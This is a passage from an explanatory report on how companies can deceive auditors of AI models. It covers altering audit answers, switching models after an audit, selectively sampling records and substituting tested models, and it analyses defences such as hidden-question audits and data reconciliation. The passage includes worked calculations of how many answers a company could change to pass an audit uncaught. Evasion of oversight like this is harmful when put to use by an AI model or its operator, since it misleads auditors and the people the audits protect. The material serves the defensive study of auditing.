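The method becomes much weaker if the company knows the set. By assumption, the set contains at least one fair model, so the company can report that model's answers and pass both tests. The proof applies to any prior knowledge that the company also has. An auditor who relies on a well-known public dataset has this problem, because the company can look up the same records and choose false answers that match them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that the auditor has to keep the records private.

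Secrecy then depends on the auditor's own staff. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that defences of this kind assume the auditor is trustworthy, and examines what happens when an auditor colludes with the company. Such an auditor could, for instance, give the company the private records.

Even when the company doesn't know the records, the auditor's chance of detecting manipulation depends on what they contain. If men and women in the records repay at equal rates, a fair set of answers looks natural, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate that the chance is zero. It rises as the gap between the two rates grows relative to τ. The calculation assumes that every plausible model is equally likely, because the auditor has no better information.

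The experiments used two datasets. One contained US census records for Minnesota in 2018, where the models predicted whether a person had a job and the groups were racial. The other contained photographs of celebrities, where the models predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling and the groups were men and women. The simulated companies used four standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers they gave the auditor.

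The companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was nearly all of their unfairness. Honest models disagreed with the labels on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so no single limit would suit every audit. The researchers then set τ at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train for each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. The gap a company could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, but in the other three settings a company could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor asked thousands of questions. The researchers attribute the difference to smiles being easy to recognise, which means good models make similar numbers of errors and the limit can be tight. Lending probably belongs with the harder tasks.

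### Models that are harder to audit

An auditor may also know what type of model the company uses. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some income, but doesn't know the cut-off. With 10,000 applicants ranked by income, the auditor can ask about the one in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half still contains the cut-off, and so on. After 14 questions, the auditor knows the decision for all 10,000. This is called adaptive questioning, because each answer determines the next question. Yan and Zhang proposed a version of it for fairness audits.

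*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this advantage survives when the model has high capacity, meaning that it can fit almost any pattern of answers. In this game, unlike the one above, the company answers truthfully during the audit but may switch models afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again.

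They measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty as the largest difference in parity gap between two models that both fit the answers. It ranges from 0, when the answers settle the gap completely, to 2, when the gap could be anything from −1 to +1. For a company whose models can fit any pattern at all, they prove that:

uncertainty = 2 − (share of men audited + share of women audited)

If the lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and the auditor tests 200 of each, the uncertainty is 2 − (0.04 + 0.04) = 1.92. After the audit, the lender could approve all 4,800 untested men and decline all 4,800 untested women. This would raise the gap from 0.11 to about 0.96 without changing any of the 400 audited decisions.

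The formula depends on how many people from each group the auditor tested, but not on which ones, so adaptive questioning can't do better than choosing applicants at random in the same proportions. In the income example, one answer determined thousands of others, but when a model can fit any pattern, its decision about one applicant doesn't restrict its decision about the next. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues extend the result to models that can memorise a limited number of cases and still predict well on the rest, as large modern models often can.

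They then tested four types of model, from simple linear ones to large collections of decision trees, with 500 settings in all. The three datasets covered students' exam results, reoffending and income, and the auditor tested a random 10 per cent of each. Uncertainty rose with capacity, and for the most flexible models it came close to the maximum of 2 on the exam and income data. The effect was weaker on the reoffending data, where none of the models reached high capacity.

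The most accurate settings were usually not the most flexible. On the two larger datasets, the models an honest company would choose for accuracy left the auditor with little uncertainty. But a company that wanted to be hard to audit could choose a more flexible model, usually losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The experiments used fairly small models on tables of data, so they don't directly measure how a language model would behave. They also assumed truthful answers, which favours the auditor, since a company that alters its answers during the test can mislead an adaptive auditor about which question to ask next.

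Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could add after an audit even if the auditor chose the questions perfectly. To widen the gap as far as possible, the company would approve the men it now declines and decline the women it now approves. Call the number of such people N, the number of audit questions B and the size of the larger group s_max. The company can then increase the gap by at least:

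(N − B) ÷ s_max

If the lender treats its 10,000 applicants as it treated the audit set, it declines 2,000 men and approves 2,450 women, so N is 4,450. With 400 questions, the possible increase is (4,450 − 400) ÷ 5,000 = 0.81. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to ask about all 4,450 people. This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions.

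Careful selection of questions can't help in the worst case, but real models are more constrained, and in experiments by Verma and colleagues, well-chosen questions did better than random ones. They chose the cases closest to the boundary between approval and refusal, since those are the easiest to flip. The advantage was larger for neural networks than for simpler models, and on the reoffending data about 50 questions were enough to leave a simple model very little room to change its decisions. To find the cases near the boundary, the auditor needs the model's decisions on the whole dataset and some measure of how close each one was. A lender that returns only "approve" or "decline" on the audit set doesn't provide this, and if it also supplied the scores, the auditor would have to check those too.

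## Hiding which questions count

If a company knows which answers will decide the result, it can alter only those. To prevent this, Godinot and colleagues propose R²esPIR, a protocol in which the company answers many more questions than the auditor will use and never learns which answers the auditor read. They call this an "oblivious" audit.

### The protocol step by step

The auditor and the lender first agree on a long list of test applications, called the candidate set. Either side can propose the list from a public dataset or the lender's records, and the other can ask for additions and deletions until the applicants resemble the people the lender serves. Suppose they settle on 40,000 applications, half of them from women.

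The lender runs its model on all 40,000 and stores the decisions in a table. It then sends the auditor a digest of the table, which commits the lender to every entry.

Next, the auditor draws 8,000 applications at random, some of which are verification queries. The auditor reads their entries through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in another party's database without revealing which one. The auditor then calculates the parity gap on those entries, as in an ordinary audit.

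A random draw is likely to resemble the whole list. The lender also has less reason to object to it, because the auditor can't have picked applications to produce a bad result.

The lender makes five times as many predictions as the auditor uses. The extra predictions take almost no compute for a loan classifier, but would take more for a large language model. The lender doesn't have to change its model or how it runs.

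### Looking up an answer in secret

The auditor could hide its choice by copying the whole table, but the lender may object because the 40,000 decisions could help a competitor imitate its model. *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes a fast way to read single entries without revealing which ones. Suppose the table holds nine decisions in a grid, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "decline", and the auditor wants the entry in row 2, column 3.

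| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The auditor writes one number for each column, 0, 0 and 1, where the 1 marks the column it wants. It encrypts the three numbers separately and sends them. The encryption adds random noise, so an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1 both look like random numbers to the lender.

For each row, the lender multiplies every entry by the encrypted number for its column and adds the results. This type of encryption lets the lender compute these sums without decrypting anything. For row 2, the sum is 0×0 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 1. The sums for the three rows are 1, 1 and 0, the same as the entries in column 3, but the lender sees them only in encrypted form. The auditor decrypts them and reads the second one.

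The lender has to use every entry in the table for every lookup, because if it could skip some, it would know that the auditor hadn't asked for them. Phones already use the technique. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* describes a caller-identification feature that gets information about a phone number from a server without the server learning the number.

Most versions of the technique assume that the database owner, here the lender, follows the rules. A dishonest lender could use a different table for each lookup, or corrupt a few entries and watch whether the auditor complains, which would reveal something about what the auditor asked for. *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) describes the version that Godinot and colleagues use, which prevents both. During setup, the auditor secretly chooses random groups of rows and obtains the column totals for each group without revealing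 the groups. For each lookup, the auditor can then work out what the lender's results should add up to within each group. A wrong result passes any one group's check at most half the time, so with 40 groups it would pass every check less than once in a trillion tries.

Godinot and colleagues timed lookups in tables of yes-or-no decisions, averaging ten runs.

| Size of table | Decisions it holds | Data exchanged per lookup | Time per lookup |
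|---|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 1 million | 8 KiB | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 128 MiB | 1 billion | 290 KiB | 28 milliseconds |
| 1 GiB | 9 billion | 855 KiB | 117 milliseconds |
| 4 GiB | 34 billion | 1.7 MiB | 1.6 seconds |
| 8 GiB | 69 billion | 2.4 MiB | 3.6 seconds |

The lender's 40,000 decisions would take up about 5 kilobytes, far less than the smallest table here. Even at 1.1 milliseconds each, 8,000 lookups would take about nine seconds. They would transfer about 64 MiB, thousands of times the size of the table. These figures leave out the one-time setup, which would be negligible for 40,000 decisions. De Castro and Lee put it at roughly 100 seconds on a single processor core for a 4 GB table and 200 seconds for 8 GB.

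The technique protects the lender's secrets less well than the auditor's. In the design Henzinger and colleagues describe, the reader decrypts a whole column, although Godinot and colleagues say the auditor learns only the answers it drew. If the 40,000 decisions sat in a grid of 200 by 200, each lookup would reveal 200 of them, and 8,000 random lookups would almost certainly reveal them all. To keep the other 32,000 private, the lender would need a stricter version.

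Guskind, Hamlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Single-Server Verifiable PIR with Updates and Universally Composable Security* that the usual guarantees of private lookups can fail when the lookups form part of a larger protocol, as they do in an audit. They define a stronger guarantee and build a version of de Castro and Lee's system that meets it.

An auditor could get much of the benefit without private lookups. The lender could attach a random string to each decision, hash the two together, and send all 40,000 hashes. The auditor would then name its 8,000 applications, and the lender would reveal those decisions. The lender couldn't adapt its answers to the draw, because it had already fixed them. But it could work out the result before replying, and claim a technical fault if it was going to fail the audit. It would also learn the auditor's questions, including the verification queries,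 which the auditor might want to use again.

### The number of changes that is enough

The lender doesn't know which 8,000 applications the auditor will draw, so it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. It also has to allow for bad luck, because the gap in a random draw may be larger than the gap in the full list. Godinot and colleagues calculate a number of changes that is enough for the company to pass with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failing that it accepts:

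m = (|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, rounded up to a whole number

γ = √(2 × ln(4/δ) ÷ n_min)

Here d is the true gap in the candidate set, ε is the tolerance, N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, n_min is its size in the draw, ln is the natural logarithm, and γ is the sampling margin. The company aims for a gap of ε − γ in the full list so that the gap in the draw will probably be no more than ε.

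The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a random sample's average differs from the true average by a given amount or more. Applying it to both groups' approval rates shows that the gap in the draw differs from the gap in the full list by γ or more with probability at most 4 × e^(−γ² × n_min ÷ 2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for γ gives the formula.

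Suppose the lender's true gap is 0.06, the tolerance is 0.05, and the lender accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing. With 4,000 women and 4,000 men in the draw:

γ = √(2 × ln(80) ÷ 4,000) = √(8.76 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.0468

m = (0.06 − 0.05 + 0.0468) × 20,000 ≈ 1,137

In the earlier audit of 8,000 known questions, the lender needed to change only 40 answers, and 50 verification queries had about an 18 per cent chance of detecting the changes. With 1,137 changes among 40,000 answers, and q still at 0.8, 50 queries have about a 68 per cent chance. The auditor would need 131 queries for a 95 per cent chance of detection, instead of about 750.

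The lender changes 28 times as many answers, but the chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed, which rises only from 0.5 to 2.8 per cent. The sampling margin, not the longer list of candidate questions, accounts for all of that rise. Without the margin, the lender would change 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 of the 40,000 answers, which is again 0.5 per cent, and the chance of detection would still be 18 per cent. The margin adds the other 937 changes. Doubling the list would double the number of changes without making any single verification query more likely to find one.

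The margin shrinks as the audit grows, because n_min is in the denominator. If the auditor drew 80,000 applications from 400,000, the margin would fall to about 0.015, the lender would change 1.2 per cent of its answers, and the auditor would catch it only 39 per cent of the time with 50 verification queries. The larger audit measures the gap more precisely, which also makes it easier for the lender to know how much to hide. Reading all 40,000 answers would also make detection less likely than drawing 8,000, because the lender could change exactly 200 and be certain to pass.

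### Tests on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to the credit-card, COMPAS and HateDay data described earlier. The simulated company again hides half of its gap and wants at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. The auditor draws half of the candidate set and uses 50 verification queries.

| Dataset and groups | Smaller group's share | Changes if questions are known | Changes if hidden | Detection if known | Detection if hidden |
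|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, education | 18% | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 46% | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit cards, age | 37% | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

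Hiding which questions count roughly doubles the chance of detection in most rows. Like the earlier rates, these figures come from the detection formula, not from tests on real companies.

The doubling partly reflects how the tests were set up. A gap can't be less than zero, so the company can reach its target only if the sampling margin is smaller than the tolerance. Godinot and colleagues say that the company couldn't reach the target in some of their tests, and that in those cases they counted the changes needed to remove the gap entirely. By their formula, the margin exceeds the tolerance in all seven tests. For credit cards and gender, the margin is about 0.047 and the tolerance is 0.014. The company therefore removes its whole gap instead of half, which doubles the share of answers it changes. The number of changes quadruples because the candidate set is also twice the size of the draw.

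A company never needs to change more answers than it takes to remove the whole gap, which explains the HateDay result. The gap there is 0.8 percentage points and the smaller group is about a twelfth of the posts, so changing 26 answers out of 36,450 eliminates it. The auditor would need more than 1,200 verification queries for an even chance of finding one of them. A gap that small may not matter much, but hiding a large gap that affects a small minority would also take few changes and so be hard to detect. If the groups in the lender's list were 39,000 men and 1,000 women, the lender could erase a ten-point gap with 100 changes, and 50 verification queries would catch it about 10 per cent of the time.

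Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing equal numbers from each group. This makes the measurement more reliable but doesn't enlarge the smaller group in the candidate set, so the auditor should also ask for a balanced list. The researchers also suggest having the company answer for the smaller group first, so that any late changes would fall in the larger group, where each one has less effect. A company that already has the full list could plan all its answers before submitting any, so the auditor would probably have to reveal the questions in stages too.

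### What a company could do instead

Godinot and colleagues describe their formula as a lower bound on the effort of cheating. It gives the fewest changes needed to reach a gap of ε − γ, but a company may be able to pass the audit without reaching that gap. Their theorem proves that 1,137 changes are enough for the lender to pass 95 per cent of the time, but fewer might also be enough.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any approval rates, so it is cautious. Godinot and colleagues also give a tighter margin, which takes into account that the auditor draws a fifth of the list. It reduces the 1,137 changes to 1,038. The lender can do much better by estimating the variation directly, since it knows its own approval rates. If it approves about half of its applicants, the gap in the draw will usually be within one percentage point of the gap in the full list. The standard normal approximation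 then gives the lender's options:

| Answers changed | Gap left in the full list | Chance of passing | Chance that 50 verification queries catch it | Chance of passing uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 200 | 0.050 | 50% | 18% | 41% |
| 450 | 0.038 | 89% | 36% | 57% |
| 530 | 0.034 | 95% | 41% | 56% |
| 1,137 | 0.003 | almost 100% | 68% | 32% |

The lender needs about 530 changes for a 95 per cent chance of passing, less than half the number the formula gives. Its best chance of passing uncaught is about 57 per cent, with about 450 changes, compared with 82 per cent from 40 changes when it knew the questions. Hiding the questions makes cheating riskier, but much less so than the comparison between 18 and 68 per cent suggests.

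A lender willing to risk failing can change less. If it changes nothing, it still passes about one time in six, so an auditor shouldn't offer a new draw to every company that fails. An honest lender with a true gap of 0.04, which is within the tolerance, would fail by chance about 16 per cent of the time.

### Answers that no customer received

Like any commitment, the digest prevents only later changes to the table. The lender could alter the 450 decisions before computing the digest, and every lookup would still pass its checks. The lender could also fill the whole table with decisions from a fairer model that it doesn't use for customers.

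Only the verification queries can reveal this. Without them, a lender that changed 530 answers would pass 95 per cent of the time with no risk of being caught. Auditors who use them can detect a complete substitution more easily than careful editing. If the fairer model disagreed with the real one on 5 per cent of applications, 50 verification queries would expose the substitution about 87 per cent of the time.

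Private lookups don't make the verification queries harder to recognise, because the lender can see all 40,000 applications. If the lender guesses which outcomes the auditor could know and doesn't alter those answers, the auditor is less likely to detect tampering, however well it hides its draw.

An auditor could avoid sharing a list by sending encrypted applications for the lender's model to process directly. Godinot and colleagues consider this approach stronger but impractical for now, because running a neural network on encrypted inputs takes far more computation than looking up stored answers and often requires changing the model.

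Hiding the draw also doesn't help if the candidate set is misleading. Suppose the lender supplies the 40,000 applications from its own records and leaves out a region where it declines most women. Every decision in the table could be genuine and match the letters customers received, but the gap between men and women would still be smaller than the one applicants face.

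## Supplied data: missing, selected or altered records

A lender's data can mislead an auditor if the lender leaves out records, selects ones that look good, or changes the values inside them. The missing region is an example of leaving out records, as is Meta's omission of scam advertisements from its Ad Library. The data a company claims to have trained a model on can have the same faults.

Missing, altered and selected records leave different traces. If a company omits an application, there is still evidence of it elsewhere, such as the letter the applicant received. If the company alters the record, the altered version contradicts that letter. Selected records are all genuine, so they don't contradict any other evidence.

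As with altered answers, a few records are enough to change the result. Suppose the lender approved 3,000 of its 5,000 male applicants and 2,450 of its 5,000 female applicants, a gap of 0.11 against a tolerance of 0.10. The lender would pass if it changed 50 women's records from "decline" to "approve". It would also pass if it deleted the records of 100 declined women, because 2,450 is half of the remaining 4,900. That deletion would remove 1 per cent of the file, and the remaining records would all be true.

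If the auditor asks only for a sample, the lender can make the gap disappear. Here it hands over 4,000 of its 10,000 records:

| | Full file | Sample handed over | Share of the full file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 3,000 | 1,100 | 37% |
| Men declined | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| Women approved | 2,450 | 1,100 | 45% |
| Women declined | 2,550 | 900 | 35% |
| Men's approval rate | 60% | 55% | |
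| Women's approval rate | 49% | 55% | |
| Gap | 0.11 | 0 | |

A fair sample would contain about 40 per cent of the records in each of the first four rows. The auditor sees only the sample, so they can't calculate the last column. Comparing the 4,000 records with applicants' letters would reveal no errors.

### Whether statistical tests notice the selection

Selecting records by outcome may leave signs in other columns. Approved applicants tend to earn more than declined ones, so a sample with too many approved women will overstate female applicants' incomes. An auditor who knows the real distribution of women's incomes could detect this.

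In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara examined whether a company could avoid leaving this trace. They compared simple selection, which takes the required number of records from each row of a table like the one above, with a method that also keeps the sample's other features as close as possible to those of a random draw.

In one experiment, a simulated lender judged 1,000 applicants by income but set a lower threshold for one group, which produced a gap of 0.2. The researchers selected 200 of these records and repeated the exercise 100 times. The simulated auditor had the incomes of 200 other applicants, but not the lender's decisions about them, and knew that only income mattered. The auditor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two samples in the share of people below any given income.

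Both kinds of selection reduced the gap to less than 0.1. When careful selection produced a sample with 60 per cent approvals in both groups, the test flagged it about 5 per cent of the time, which is also how often it flagged honest samples. It flagged simple selection more often. The results were similar for the COMPAS criminal records and for US census data on income, where the researchers measured the overall distance between datasets because standard tests on many columns at once were too weak. They also proved that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a limited ability to detect careful selection, even when the auditor knows the true distribution of applicants.

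These results cover particular tests, and small samples also helped the simulated lender. It actually approved 70 per cent of the favoured group, so in a sample showing 60 per cent, the share of people above that group's income bar must be ten points too low. Chance alone produces a difference that large more than one time in ten when each sample has about 100 people from the group, but almost never when each has 1,000.

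Larger samples would not help if the lender's decisions depended partly on something the records don't show, such as a loan officer's judgement. Approved and declined women could then have identical incomes, so a sample could include too many approved women without changing the income distribution. Fukuchi and colleagues note that a decision-maker whose rule is partly random can deceive an auditor more easily. They conclude that passing a fairness tool's test is not enough evidence of fairness, and they call for social mechanisms to certify the results.

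### Half of Facebook's American users

Data can also be incomplete by accident. Social Science One, a research consortium, gave academics a dataset from Facebook. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, describe it as more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. In September 2021 Facebook disclosed that it had left out American users with no detectable political leanings, roughly half of its users in the country. According to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, Facebook had shared the data in February 2020, and dozens of papers had used it by the time of the disclosure.

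Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault by comparing the dataset with a public report on Facebook's most widely viewed content. Facebook blamed a "technical error". *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that the company also told researchers its data on other countries did not appear to be inaccurate, but this too was the company's own claim. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) mentions one researcher who feared that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

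The evidence points to a mistake. Facebook had published the report that exposed the fault, and the fault made the company look worse. In a 2022 addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data. For December 2018, fake news accounted for 10 per cent of clicks in the faulty version and 7 per cent in the corrected one, because the missing users clicked on fake news less. Data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, also gave 7 per cent when limited to the same links.

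The same comparison showed that a rule Facebook had disclosed distorted the data more than the mistake did. The dataset covers only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to be shared publicly than other links. In Nielsen's data, fake news made up 2.5 per cent of all clicks from Facebook. The rule therefore made fake news look nearly three times as common as it was, and the mistake inflated the figure by a further factor of about 1.4.

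### The 2020 election study

Records can be accurate and complete but describe an unusual period, as in the Facebook study that Godinot and colleagues cite, in which the algorithm changed without notice. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues, a team that included Meta employees, gave randomly chosen users a feed in reverse chronological order. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the normal algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

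During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to reduce the visibility of unreliable news around the US election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the article did not report these changes, although they altered the comparison feed. They estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

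A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 per cent on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 68. That is about 32 per cent lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41 per cent lower.

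Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the two periods don't align exactly and that untrustworthy content can be measured in different ways. They also relied on a dataset from Meta, the same collection of links that Social Science One distributed. But in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, a study with Meta co-authors, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues also found that misinformation dropped sharply during the periods of aggressive moderation.

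The dispute is mainly about disclosure and interpretation, not falsified data. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original authors replied that their results compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The election gave Meta an obvious reason, unrelated to the study, to make the changes. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew researchers were studying it could change its system to improve its image.

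*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, also depends on Meta for its labels. It found that average users saw little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Such sources made up 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu explains that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. He argues that the finding really concerns exposure to detected repeat offenders.

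The lender's file could have a similar problem. If staff mark an application as "withdrawn" whenever they persuade someone not to proceed, that application is never counted as a refusal, even though no record is missing.

Wagner judged the project's research trustworthy, but Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes him as calling the project "independence by permission from Meta" and not a model for future collaborations.

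### Gaps in TikTok's research interface

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. In July 2023, TikTok opened its research interface, which lets programs request details of videos, to European researchers. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues tested it in *TikTok's Research API* (2025), using videos from TikTok users who had donated their data.

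The donations contained about 260,000 videos. For 70,239 of them, the interface at first returned no information and no useful explanation. The researchers checked TikTok itself and found that 62.7 per cent of these missing videos were still public. By repeating their requests over several weeks, they recovered about 18 per cent of the missing videos, but 46 per cent were still public on TikTok and unavailable through the interface. These made up about one in eight of the donated videos.

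Some of the gaps look like software faults. The researchers requested videos in batches of 100, and when a batch included a video that was no longer public, the interface sometimes left out public ones too. Other gaps followed a pattern. TikTok documents that the interface excludes Canadian creators, but it also consistently left out almost 10,000 advertisements and some of TikTok's own announcements, including its chief executive's response to a proposed US ban, which had more than 30 million views. The researchers could not explain about 21 per cent of the 70,239 videos. Consistent exclusions suggest a deliberate rule, but the rule might exist for copyright or privacy reasons, and the researchers do not accuse TikTok of wrongdoing.

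The interface has also returned wrong values. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared it with what TikTok displayed publicly. Researchers studying the 2024 European elections found that the interface underreported views and shares of political parties' videos (Tech Policy Press, *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA*). It seemed to draw on an outdated or incorrect database, and by July 2024 the differences had almost disappeared.

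That repair suggests a fault, although undercounting views would also make political content on TikTok look less influential than it was. *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) later found lower view counts but higher comment and share counts in the interface than in data collected by hand. Errors in both directions are easier to explain as a fault than as an attempt to make the company look good.

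### Checks on supplied data

No single check catches every problem, so an auditor needs to combine them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor draws the sample | Selection by the company | Records missing from the full list; altered values |
| Compare totals with independent figures | Missing or invented records | Selection from a complete list; altered values that leave the totals unchanged |
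| Compare distributions with an outside source | Missing groups; careless selection | Careful selection |
| Users donate their own records | Missing records; altered values | Cases that no donor holds |
| Trace records back to their origin | Invented records; altered values | Missing records; selection |
| Trace real events to the records | Missing records | Invented records |

The simplest remedy for selection is for the auditor to draw the sample. The lender first commits to its full file, and the auditor then chooses 4,000 records at random. In the example above, the gap in the sample would usually fall between 0.09 and 0.13, instead of the zero that the lender arranged. But random sampling can't recover a region that the lender left out of the full file.

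To find missing records, the auditor can reconcile the file, which means comparing its totals with figures from elsewhere and explaining any difference. Lenders commonly request a credit report on each applicant, so a credit bureau's count of requests should be close to the number of applications. If the bureau counted 10,000 and the file has 9,900, the auditor has 100 cases to explain.

A discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as duplicate requests. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that the interface delivered at most 65 per cent of 72,000 requested videos, which TikTok attributes in its documentation to deleted and private videos. Giglietto also made his discovery by reconciling figures, but both sets came from Facebook. Such a comparison works well for catching mistakes, but a company that set out to deceive could make its publications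 agree.

Comparing distributions requires an outside source that measures the same thing. The Markup, a technology news outlet, collected what a panel of Facebook users saw in their feeds. Its *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) reports that ranking the top 20 websites by how many people saw a link to each, which is Facebook's method, produced a list that resembled Facebook's. When the journalists instead counted how often links appeared, many sensationalist sites ranked ahead of mainstream news. The panel data supported Facebook's figures, but Facebook's choice of measure gave a more flattering picture.

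Data donation can expose missing records even when the donors aren't representative of all applicants. A single genuine application missing from the lender's file proves that the file is incomplete. In the earlier example, the lender deleted the records of 100 declined women. With donors chosen at random from all 10,000 applicants, the auditor would need about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those women. If the auditor recruited only declined women, about 75 would be enough. The lender must also be unable to identify the donors in advance, or it would keep their records in the file.

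Companies can also obstruct this kind of collection. Engadget reports that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who used a browser extension to gather political advertisements, calling the practice "unauthorized scraping". Researchers can avoid recruiting volunteers by running their own accounts. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access* (2026) describes reconstructing the full feeds of two such accounts during two election periods and comparing them with the platforms' research data.

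An auditor can trace records in two directions to find different problems. To find invented records and altered values, the auditor picks a record from the file and looks for evidence of the event behind it, such as the application form, the letter and, for an approved loan, the bank's record of the payment. To find omissions, the auditor picks a real applicant and looks for her in the file. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues worked in this second direction when they took videos that people had watched and looked for them in TikTok's interface. A researcher who had asked the interface for videos with a particular hashtag would have received a plausible list and had no way of knowing what was missing.

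## Supplied models: is the tested model the one people use?

If the lender gives the auditor a copy of its model, the auditor can run any application through it without relying on the lender's answers. But the copy may not be the model that decides real applications. The same doubt applies if the lender keeps the model and sets up a special interface for the audit.

Model substitution means giving the auditor a different model from the one users get. Most of the relevant research is about a similar problem, in which a customer pays for access to a particular language model and the seller secretly runs a cheaper one. In both cases, the question is whether two sources of answers run the same model.

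### How the two models can differ

The model a company supplies may be a different version from the one people use. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 examples of computer code. A statistical test then detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs, so an update meant for one task can change behavior that an auditor measured on another.

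Companies also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation). Storing 16-bit weights in 4 bits takes a quarter of the memory, but the rounding shifts every output slightly. If the lender approves scores of 0.500 and above, an applicant whose score falls from 0.502 to 0.498 is now rejected. If four of the 200 women in the audit set drop below the cut-off and no men do, the gap in approval rates widens by two percentage points, although the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

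Other differences lie outside the weights. A system prompt gives a language model instructions before each user's message, and a harmful one can make the model answer dangerous requests even though its weights are unchanged. A filter is a separate program that blocks some requests or replies. If the auditor tests a model with its filter on and the company sells access without it, the results overstate the safety of the model being sold.

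*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far safety results can differ between official services and unofficial resellers that claim to offer the same models. The researchers sent harmful requests to both and rated how harmful the replies were. Under one attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety test run through a reseller would have made the model look safer than it was. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official service. Zhang and colleagues point out that such differences don't reveal their cause.

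Many differences between the tested model and the one people use have ordinary explanations. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a provider may send requests to another variant because the requested one is overloaded. Compression is legitimate if the auditor tests the compressed model, or if the company discloses the compression and the auditor measures its effect. It becomes substitution when the company presents results from one model as results for another, whether deliberately or by accident.

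### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone can download. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of replies. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it released.

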